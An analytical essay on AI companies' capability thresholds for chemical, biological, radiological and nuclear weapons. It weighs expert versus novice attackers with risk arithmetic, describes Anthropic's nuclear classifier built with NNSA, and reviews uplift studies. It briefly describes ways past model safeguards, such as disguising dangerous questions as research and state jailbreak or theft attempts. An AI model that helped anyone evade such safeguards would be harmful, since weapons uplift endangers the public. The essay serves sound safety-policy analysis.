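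In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the people in the second step of the argument, who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, and thought it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He argued that this almost follows from the law of large numbers if a randomly chosen person has a small but real chance of wanting to destroy a city.

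Bostrom also saw that the number of possible attackers isn't all that matters, because a more destructive attack can threaten the world even if it is harder to carry out. He compared two technologies that each took five semi-skilled people a year to use. If the result was one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if it was a disease that could kill billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years. The reversal in the example above shows the same effect with smaller numbers.

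Sandbrink applied this reasoning to AI in 2023, arguing that language models would mainly enlarge the pool. A year later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gave the version closest to the companies' thresholds. Its first "tripwire", Karnofsky's word for a capability threshold, covers a model that could advise someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise, as well as a human expert could. Only a small percentage of people have the expertise to make such a weapon, he wrote, and the overlap with those who would want to is "even smaller". A capable enough model would give everyone who used it an expert adviser. A separate tripwire covers models that help state programmes, which could do much more damage.

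Karnofsky gives more of the reasoning than any of the companies had, and he remarks that they published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. But his essay isn't independent support for their choice, because he is married to Anthropic's president, which he disclosed, and he developed his tripwires partly through conversations with staff working on the companies' own thresholds. He and his collaborators made rough estimates of the damage, but the essay doesn't include the calculations.

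### First to appear, or first to matter?

People who defend novice thresholds may be claiming either that helping novices is the first dangerous ability models acquire, or that it's the first ability that adds enough risk to act on. These claims are easy to confuse because a list of thresholds looks like a timeline.

The thresholds depend only on the second claim. The first is probably false, because weaker models can help specialists before any model can help a beginner. The order in which models come to help each group affects only one term of the formula, the chance of success, but the case for safeguards depends on the whole product. Experts' chances can rise years before novices' do and still add little harm, because so few experts intend to cause it. Even if the first claim were true, it would not be enough to justify the thresholds. If a model helped novices before anyone else but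 only raised their chances from one in a billion to two in a billion, no one would need to do much about it.

Karnofsky has separate criteria for timing and damage. One is that an ability "might emerge relatively soon", which doesn't mean it would emerge first. Another is that the threat has a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion.

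To defend the second claim properly, a developer would have to say how much risk is enough. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting with that question, as other industries already do. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. An AI developer would first choose a similar limit, then work out which abilities would push the risk past it, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies were mostly asking whether a capability could possibly lead to a disaster, and paying less attention to how likely that was. They point out that this can make thresholds too strict, since a capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious people there are and on their means and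 willingness.

A limit on risk wouldn't need to mention novices. Suppose the developer in the invented example refuses to add more than 0.005 units of expected harm a year. If all attacks are equally harmful, the model exceeds the limit only because it helps novices. If experts' attacks are 100 times as harmful, a model that raised experts' chance of success from 10% to 10.5% would reach the limit without helping novices at all. In that case, the developer should start with experts, even though its tolerance for risk hasn't changed.

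### An attempt with real estimates

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put estimates into a similar formula. He considered individuals and very small groups who might try to start an epidemic, and asked what would change if future AI could coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. The last row of this table multiplies the rows above it and leaves out his allowance for people who get caught or fail for other reasons outside the laboratory.

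| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a dangerous virus, without and with AI | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Expected attempts a year by people who are able | 0.009, then 0.018 | 0.006, then 0.132 | 0.002, then 0.040 |

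Without AI, the biologists are the most dangerous group, even though they are by far the smallest. AI doubles the danger they pose, but this is only about 5% of the total increase. STEM graduates, who roughly match Anthropic's description of a novice, account for almost three-quarters of it. So it's consistent to think that experts are the main danger today and that novices are the main danger AI would add, and a threshold for AI models should be based on the danger AI adds.

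In Righetti's full model, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. He thinks this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. By the arithmetic above, helping only the biologists would add perhaps a tenth as many deaths at most. This is the best published support for the second claim.

It's still weak support, because the inputs are judgements. His 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the low end is no higher than his central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar but somewhat lower figures, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Nobody can do much better for now because there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check such estimates against, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

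Righetti also left out state programmes and larger organisations, so his figures can't show how a novice compares with a well-funded team of experts.

### Are skilled people less willing, or more?

The invented example gave experts and novices the same share of people with intent. The real shares could differ in either direction.

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that experts would be less willing to carry out an attack because they have reputations to protect, which would strengthen the case for starting with novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average mass shooter in the United States has no particular expertise or resources. That fits OpenAI's suggestion only loosely, because shooting people takes little skill, so mass shooters are weak evidence of who would spend a year on a biological weapon.

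Righetti assumed the opposite, that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as STEM graduates. The best-known cases seem to support this, since Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist and the scientist blamed for the anthrax letters were both highly trained. But unskilled people who wanted to do the same may have given up early without being noticed, so the known cases probably overstate the link between training and attempting an attack.

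A tenfold difference would change the result in the invented example, because experts would then add 0.010 successes and novices 0.009. It doesn't change the result in Righetti's estimates, because he expects AI to help STEM graduates much more than the example assumes it helps novices. The link between skill and intent is therefore a serious objection if AI helps novices only slightly, and a much weaker one if it helps them a lot.

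Some people also acquire the skill because they want to attack. Sotos treats this as the extreme case, in which one person is certain to act and the average willingness of everyone else no longer matters. Such a person may now need years of training, and many would presumably lose interest or fail along the way. A good enough AI tutor would shorten the training. This is a reason to take novices seriously, because a would-be attacker who hasn't started training is still a novice.

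Willingness to attack can also change. Sandbrink thought that more people would try if the work looked easier, and Righetti doubles the share who would try in the two less trained groups once they have AI. Bostrom expected a first successful attack to give other people the idea. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposed shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. If that worked equally well on experts and novices, it would reduce the total danger without changing which group posed more of it.

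### Novices who never finish

Most novices who tried to make a weapon would give up, fail or get caught. Sceptics can fairly say that a model's good explanation of one step doesn't enable anyone to complete the others.

The formula allows for this because the chance of success covers the whole route from idea to attack. Suppose the route has four stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, the novices' starting figure in the invented example. If a model makes one stage certain and does nothing for the other three, the chance rises to 0.1%, their final figure. So the example already assumes that three of the four stages are as hard as before.

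This answer fails if one of the remaining stages is close to impossible. If a beginner has a one in a million chance of getting through the practical work, multiplying the overall chance by ten makes no real difference. Anterola and colleagues make this point about biological weapons, where AI has so far helped most with information, and physical work and hands-on skill still hold people back. But they caution against relying on these obstacles, because there may be several ways past each one, so blocking one way protects less than it seems to. Laboratory automation and specialised biological software are also reducing some of the physical obstacles.

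The chance of getting caught also matters, but in Righetti's estimates it differs too little between the groups to change the ranking. His allowance for people who are stopped differs by about a factor of two between biologists and everyone else, while the increase in attempts is 14 times as large among STEM graduates as among biologists.

Karnofsky adds that the danger depends partly on how well prepared society is. For instance, tighter control of key materials could keep novices' chance of success low even if models became excellent at teaching them. The novice threshold would then be too cautious, and developers would have reason to raise it.

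### Experts who gain more

OpenAI's 2024 study measured larger gains for experts than for students, which raises the question of why a threshold should focus on people who benefit less. In the invented example, novices add more harm in total even though each expert gains over a hundred times as much as each novice. Righetti also accepts that experts gain more, with a gain of 20 percentage points for biologists and 10 for STEM graduates.

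Helping experts can also add only a limited number of successful attacks. In the example, an average of just 0.01 experts have intent each year, so even a model that made every expert certain to succeed would add only 0.009 successes a year. Novices would produce that many even if 999 in 1,000 of them failed. If all attacks are equally harmful, a larger gain per expert is a poor reason to start with experts, unless novices gain practically nothing.

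Larger gains for experts matter more if they change what experts attempt. A model might help a specialist finish a familiar job sooner, or help her make something much worse than she could have made alone. The second kind of help increases the harm from each success, which isn't capped the way the probability of success is.

### A few very bad attacks

If the worst attacks do most of the damage and only skilled people can carry them out, a developer that sets priorities by the number of potential attackers will protect against the wrong people. With a break-even ratio of 9, experts become the greater concern once their attacks do more than nine times as much damage as novices' attacks, which is conceivable.

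The frameworks address this mainly by treating the worst weapons separately, as METR's sample policy and Karnofsky's second tripwire also do. This makes sense under the formula, because a small group deserves attention when the harm per success is large enough to offset the group's size.

The usual scheme leaves a gap, though, for experts who use known weapons, because it assumes that a known weapon does about as much damage whoever makes it. This may be roughly true for a contagious disease, which spreads by itself once released. Righetti makes the same assumption, and his central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths whoever starts it. The damage from a weapon that doesn't spread depends more on how much the attackers can make and how well they deliver it, and a trained team could easily do ten times as much harm as a beginner. A model that helped only such teams could then add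 more harm than one that reached a novice threshold, without reaching any threshold.

The groups may also become harder to separate. Sandbrink considered terrorism with a specially designed disease unlikely, because few people have the motive and the work would take a lot of skill, time and money. But he expected those barriers to fall as AI assistants improved. Knowledge that begins with specialists becomes much more dangerous once many other people can use it. Righetti found that if AI also helped people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000.

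The formula leaves out the fact that safeguards work better against some attackers than others and have downsides. Karnofsky thought that protections against state programmes might have to withstand determined, state-backed attempts to jailbreak or steal a model, which is far harder than stopping an amateur. A specialist can also pass off a dangerous question as ordinary research, and a filter strict enough to stop her would block many honest scientists. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone deciding how much risk to accept has to weigh such downsides and the benefits of the technology. A developer could therefore believe that experts add somewhat more harm than novices and still start with novices, because ordinary safeguards prevent the most harm there relative to their downsides.

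## Does a novice threshold fit nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons?

A novice threshold fits biological weapons best, chemical weapons fairly well, and radiological and nuclear weapons badly. It makes sense where lack of knowledge is the main barrier, because a model that supplies the knowledge then removes most of that barrier. Lack of knowledge is not the main barrier to nuclear weapons, because nobody can build one without material that governments guard very closely.

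Developers started with one threshold for all four weapon types anyway. OpenAI put them in a single category in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic described a person with the same basic technical background for every type. They probably did so because governments had grouped these weapons as CBRN for years. The grouping suits emergency planners, since all four kinds of attack call for protective equipment and specialised medical care. But it is based on the weapons' effects, while a novice threshold depends on what the attacker lacks.

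Companies concentrated on biology even though their thresholds also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards for Claude Opus 4 against CBRN weapons in general, but it later explained that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of its tests and safety measures because of their potential consequences.

### How the four differ

| | Is knowledge the main barrier? | Control of materials and equipment | Possible harm | Can it spread by itself? |
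|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Largely, including hands-on skill | Partial, since most equipment has ordinary uses | Up to millions of deaths | Yes, if contagious |
| Chemical | Partly, and people can write more of it down | Partial, since many materials have industrial uses | Usually far smaller | No |
| Radiological | Less than getting the material | Licensing, but with many civilian users | Few immediate deaths, but costly contamination | No |
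| Nuclear | It is one of several large barriers | Very tight | Destruction of much of a city | No |

These entries are rough, and biology varies the most of the four. Anthrax, for example, doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an anthrax weapon is more like a chemical weapon than a pandemic.

The actor-pool argument is strongest for contagious pathogens, which could spread widely even if a novice made only a small amount and delivered it badly.

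The control of materials can matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a small group's chance of getting the knowledge right from 1% to 50%, whichever weapon it wants. The group has a 1 in 100 chance of managing everything else for a chemical weapon, and a 1 in 10 million chance for a nuclear one. The chemical attack would kill 20 people and the nuclear one 100,000. For each group that tries, the model adds:

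- chemical: 0.49 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.1 deaths
- nuclear: 0.49 × 0.0000001 × 100,000 ≈ 0.005 deaths

The chemical help adds twenty times as much expected harm, although the nuclear attack is 5,000 times as deadly. If the group instead had a 1 in 100,000 chance of managing everything else for the nuclear weapon, the nuclear help would add five times as much expected harm as the chemical help. So an estimate of the nuclear risk depends heavily on how well governments guard the material, which an AI company can't learn by testing its model.

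### Why OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI separated "tracked" categories, which have thresholds, from "research" categories, which cover abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its five criteria for tracking. It moved nuclear and radiological threats into the research group.

OpenAI's reasons were mostly about nuclear weapons. Basic information about their design is public, but the information and expertise needed to make a working weapon are extensive and classified. Building one also requires specialised equipment and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

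OpenAI didn't specify which of its five criteria nuclear threats failed, but it can't have been severity. The physical barriers make the threat less plausible, since even a novice with perfect instructions can't build a weapon without fissile material. Secrecy makes it less measurable, because a company can't mark a test without knowing the right answers.

OpenAI also stopped describing the nuclear danger in terms of novices. It now wants to study an ability that would "enable or significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". That description seems to fit a government with a secret programme much better than a science graduate, who would have no programme to accelerate. If it is right, a nuclear threshold based on novices would be designed around the wrong kind of actor.

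OpenAI said that after the move it still built safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about making these weapons, and tested how well the models refused them. It said that if it found a dangerous nuclear or radiological ability, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it no longer had a published level of ability at which it had to act.

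Thirteen months later, OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons in its Frontier Governance Framework and promised more research. The framework has a CBRN heading and includes all four types of weapon in its definition of the risk, but its novice tier covers only biological and chemical threats.

### Testing for secrets

A company can test a model on biology by hiring biologists to write questions and grade the answers. This doesn't work for the secret parts of nuclear weapons design, because the people who know the right answers can't share them with the company, and no one else can tell whether a confident answer is correct. Even a list of the questions a model got wrong might reveal secret information.

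Companies can still test how well a model handles public information, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. The company found that the nuclear answers added little, which is reassuring about what the model repeats, but less so about what it could work out. A strong enough model might use public physics to infer part of a secret it has never read, and the company's own testers might not recognise that it had.

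To bring in people with access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership's purpose as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

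NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. They turned the list into a classifier, a program that automatically sorts the worrying conversations from the harmless ones.

NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test prompts. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

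These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, since all the errors came from that group (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). Real conversations are almost all harmless, so the false alarm rate matters much more in use than in the test. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 50 harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

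When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is better evidence that the classifier works than the results on artificial prompts, although the red teamers were asking deliberately worrying questions and a real attacker might be more careful.

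The classifier detects what a conversation is about but can't measure how much Claude would help. Anthropic published the classifier's scores in its August 2025 announcement, but not what NNSA had learned about Claude's nuclear abilities. The project therefore shows that a developer can add nuclear safeguards without first deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it.

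### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people straight away. Most of the damage would come from fear, evacuation and a long, expensive clean-up. Only an extreme case could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, probably through economic damage rather than casualties.

Fissile material suitable for a nuclear bomb is scarce, and governments hold most of it. Many more organisations hold the radioactive materials relevant to radiological weapons, because hospitals and industry use them every day under licence. Getting the material is still usually a bigger obstacle than knowing what to do with it. A model that explains things well removes the smaller obstacle, and controls on the material probably do more to prevent an attack than safeguards on the model.

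OpenAI's argument about secrecy is also much weaker for radiological weapons, which don't require the classified knowledge behind a nuclear bomb. OpenAI didn't give a separate reason for moving them. It said that nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe, that it would put nuclear research first, and that this research also informed its work on radiological weapons. It's doubtful how much nuclear research can inform that work, because the barriers to the two weapons are so different. Showing that a model can't help anyone build a nuclear bomb provides almost no evidence about whether it could help with a radiological weapon.

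### Chemical weapons

Most frameworks group chemical weapons with biological ones, even though chemical weapons usually do less harm. The best reason for this is that the argument for a novice threshold still mostly applies to them. Lack of knowledge is a significant part of what stops people from making chemical weapons, many of the materials have industrial uses, and a group without state backing has already carried out fatal chemical attacks. Secrecy is also much less of an obstacle when companies hire chemists to test their models.

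The difficulty is that a novice's chemical attack may not be severe enough for these frameworks to cover. Aum Shinrikyo's two nerve gas attacks killed 20 people in total, so neither reached the 50-death mark in OpenAI's legal framework. A novice would probably kill fewer people than a cult with money and trained staff. Since February 2026, Anthropic's lower threshold has covered only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so it may exclude most chemical attacks a novice could manage.

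OpenAI uses its biological tests to assess both biological and chemical weapons risk. It explains in a footnote that biological threats are potentially more severe. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High, its stated concern was biological harm, but the rating also triggered safeguards for chemistry.

The greater severity of biological weapons is a good reason to spend more on biological tests, but not to expect those tests to measure chemical risk. Using them to decide when to add chemical safeguards is safe if models become dangerous in biology first, because the safeguards will then be in place early, but they will be late if models become dangerous in chemistry first.

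AI may help novices with chemical weapons first, because written advice should help more where the skill is easier to write down. This fits Richard Danzig's view of chemical weapons and Aum's greater success with them.

This matters less for now because OpenAI already rates its leading models High for the joint category. It would matter more for a model trained mainly on chemistry, which could do badly on biological tests and still give good advice on chemistry. OpenAI allows other evidence to influence its decision, so staff who noticed the problem wouldn't have to rely on the biological score.

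### What each developer covers now

| Framework | Weapons the entry trigger covers | Treatment of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | A separate legal document covers all four |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological | A research category, plus refusals |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | All four | None left out |
| Amazon, in use in January 2026 | All four | None left out |

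Anthropic hasn't given a specific reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons. The changelog in its current policy describes the February 2026 version only as a comprehensive rewrite. When Anthropic announced that version, it said its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse had mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons and attackers with modest resources and expertise. The new threshold may therefore describe what the company was already doing. Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February 2026, covers its "most highly prioritized threat models" and leaves wider legal requirements to separate documents.

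One of those documents is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for California's law. In it, Anthropic describes how it assesses and reduces chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. So the company still deals with all four, but its main safety policy sets thresholds for only two.

Google DeepMind's single level suits these different weapons better than most thresholds do, because it is based on expected harm, which can in principle account for both an extremely unlikely nuclear attack and a likelier but smaller chemical one. The level that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 for "significant but not severe harm" also suits chemical and radiological weapons, which might never reach its critical level. The threshold is harder to apply to nuclear weapons because it concerns people with low to medium resources, and anyone who could obtain fissile material would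 probably have more than that.

Amazon's wording is the hardest to apply to nuclear weapons. A non-expert could not "reliably" make one without fissile material, however much instruction they received, so the nuclear part of the threshold would work only if testers assumed the person already had the material.

The safeguards companies have activated follow the narrower pattern. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry safety report which found that several developers had recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

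### One threshold or several?

A single threshold is simpler because much the same filters, account checks and protections against theft work for all four types of weapon. Separate thresholds might lead to the same safeguards with more paperwork. A single threshold also makes companies less likely to overlook a weapon. A company that promises to assess all four has to address nuclear risk each time, even if only to conclude that its model adds little.

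The law also gives companies a reason to use the broad heading, because the EU's Code of Practice treats CBRN as a single risk. A company that sells its models in Europe and California must cover all four types of weapon anyway, and may prefer to cover them together.

But the law doesn't require one threshold. As METR notes in its template, the Code lets developers set their own tiers. A company could therefore assess CBRN as one risk while setting a novice tier for biology and chemistry and a different tier for nuclear weapons.

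The argument for separate thresholds is that each could specify the attacker and the evidence relevant to that weapon. A nuclear threshold could cover help to a secret state programme, with government specialists judging whether a model had crossed it. A radiological threshold could be based on economic damage, since deaths are a poor measure of that weapon's harm. The public would also learn more if companies reported the results separately. When a company now announces that a model may have crossed a CBRN threshold, people could reasonably think the model might help someone build a nuclear bomb, even though the evidence was almost entirely about biology.

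Separate thresholds would be harder to write, and outsiders could hardly check the nuclear one. This difficulty in checking is a fair objection to publishing detailed nuclear criteria, but it applies equally to the nuclear part of a shared threshold. On balance, the case for a separate threshold is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the attacker, the main barrier and the people able to run the tests are all different. Chemical weapons can reasonably share a threshold with biological ones, provided that developers test for chemistry too.

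## Has evidence since 2025 supported the choice of novices?

The evidence supports the choice only in part. Chatbots now help novices answer difficult biology questions, and novices who use them sometimes do better than experts. But the largest laboratory trial did not find that chatbots helped more novices complete the practical work. That trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and a later analysis suggests that bad advice from those models caused many of the failures.

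The actor-pool argument holds only if models can get at least some novices past the barriers that used to stop them, so it depends on this evidence.

### Models that outscore virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, of which 172 include images, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones, so blind guessing would succeed at most about once in 16 questions. Experts scored about 22% when given 15 to 30 minutes per question and allowed to use anything except chatbots and colleagues.

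In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The gap has since widened. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, two and a half times the experts' average.

A high score doesn't show uplift, though. An expert wrote each question and included the relevant details, but a beginner whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter.

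### Novices at a computer

Anthropic tested novices before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, reports that these trials found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had tested as few as eight to ten people, usually with one model. Trials that small are weak evidence of how much a model helps novices in general, because one unusually able person can change the result.

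The Scale AI and SecureBio study had 57 novices. Ten of them, from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computing task, either with chatbots or without. The chatbots were mainly models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

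With chatbots, the novices' accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Its 95% range is 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone, no better than guessing, and 28% with chatbots, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with chatbots also beat experts on a similar test about human pathogens (41% against 31%), but scored lower on one about molecular biology (25% against 33%). The experts had no chatbots and much less time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices.

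People who had studied English or philosophy outscored virologists, but mostly because of the models. On the pathogen test, the novices' score was almost identical to the average score of the models working alone, and on several other tests the models did better without them. A novice can do well on a written test by copying out a model's answer, but copying is not enough for lab work such as keeping cells alive.

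Chatbots made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the chatbot group scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%. The researchers suspect that a chatbot would have helped mainly by finding the right source, which was unnecessary because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

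### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial whose early results Google DeepMind had considered when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that they randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four in five participants were undergraduates, half were studying a biological science, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They are similar to the people Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their thresholds.

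Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher. Using a harmless virus, they worked on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made beforehand by 77 forecasters, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Hardly any of them expected this result.

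| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate estimates, greatly overestimating how many beginners could do the work at all. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

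There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the chatbot group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. More people in the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

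The trial probably rules out a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but not a moderate one. It found nothing close to the elevenfold rise in ability that Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, had earlier assumed for STEM graduates, though his estimate was about future AI.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But it may have understated what chatbots could do. METR suggests that many participants were slow to learn how to use them well, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work. However, people who used chatbots more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

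After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of people with chatbots to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates many people's view that the result proved tacit knowledge was still a strong barrier. It examined the DNA assembly task, which participants had to plan on a computer before doing anything by hand. According to the original records, 56 people in the chatbot group chose the right materials but only 12 went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of practical skill.

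The participants' notebooks told a different story. Many had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had actually gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work. The success rate at the practical stage therefore changes a great deal:

- on the original count: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%
- on the new count: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The higher figure is an upper estimate for the group as a whole, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even among them, more than half failed. But the chat transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, which a beginner had little chance of noticing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice wouldn't necessarily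 produce many more successes, though, because the novice would still have to do the practical work.

This helps explain why the written tests and the laboratory trial disagree. In a written test, the model usually gets a clear question and is marked on a single answer. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice a problem, describe it, judge the reply and carry it out, many times over several weeks. One undetected mistake can ruin all the later work. The internet alone was also a stronger baseline in the laboratory. It barely helped novices on the virology questions, but more than half of those who had only the internet in the laboratory learned to grow cells.

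These results give some support to both sides of the older dispute over tacit knowledge. Sceptics such as Kathleen Vogel can point out that 94% of the participants did not finish, despite having eight weeks, a good laboratory and ample written information. Pipetting was hard for them, as it had been for the Manchester amateurs. So few participants passed at first that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because watching someone work conveys things that text does not.

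But growing cells was supposed to be hard for the same reason. Scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, and the researchers had expected far fewer beginners to manage it alone. Nine novices also finished all three core tasks without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience to keep people safe, because some misuse might need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support for individual skills but much less for a whole project. "Tacit knowledge" seems to cover several barriers that differ greatly in difficulty, so an average across them is a poor guide to any one.

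### Do experts gain more?

The two large studies can't answer this because experts didn't use a chatbot in either one. In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience did not benefit significantly more or less from the chatbot when growing cells, but all the participants were beginners, so their experience varied little.

Anthropic's 2026 exercises come closer, though they are very small and most of the participants had doctorates. In a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Anthropic calls the chemists non-experts, but by the frameworks' definitions they are far from novices. Anthropic also concluded that users with more scientific expertise benefited more from the model, which is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 test, where experts gained more than students.

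A second exercise seems to point the other way. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

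Six teams are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Anthropic also reported no comparison teams working without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists instead scored slightly higher, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Specialists could still spot technical problems that the model had missed.

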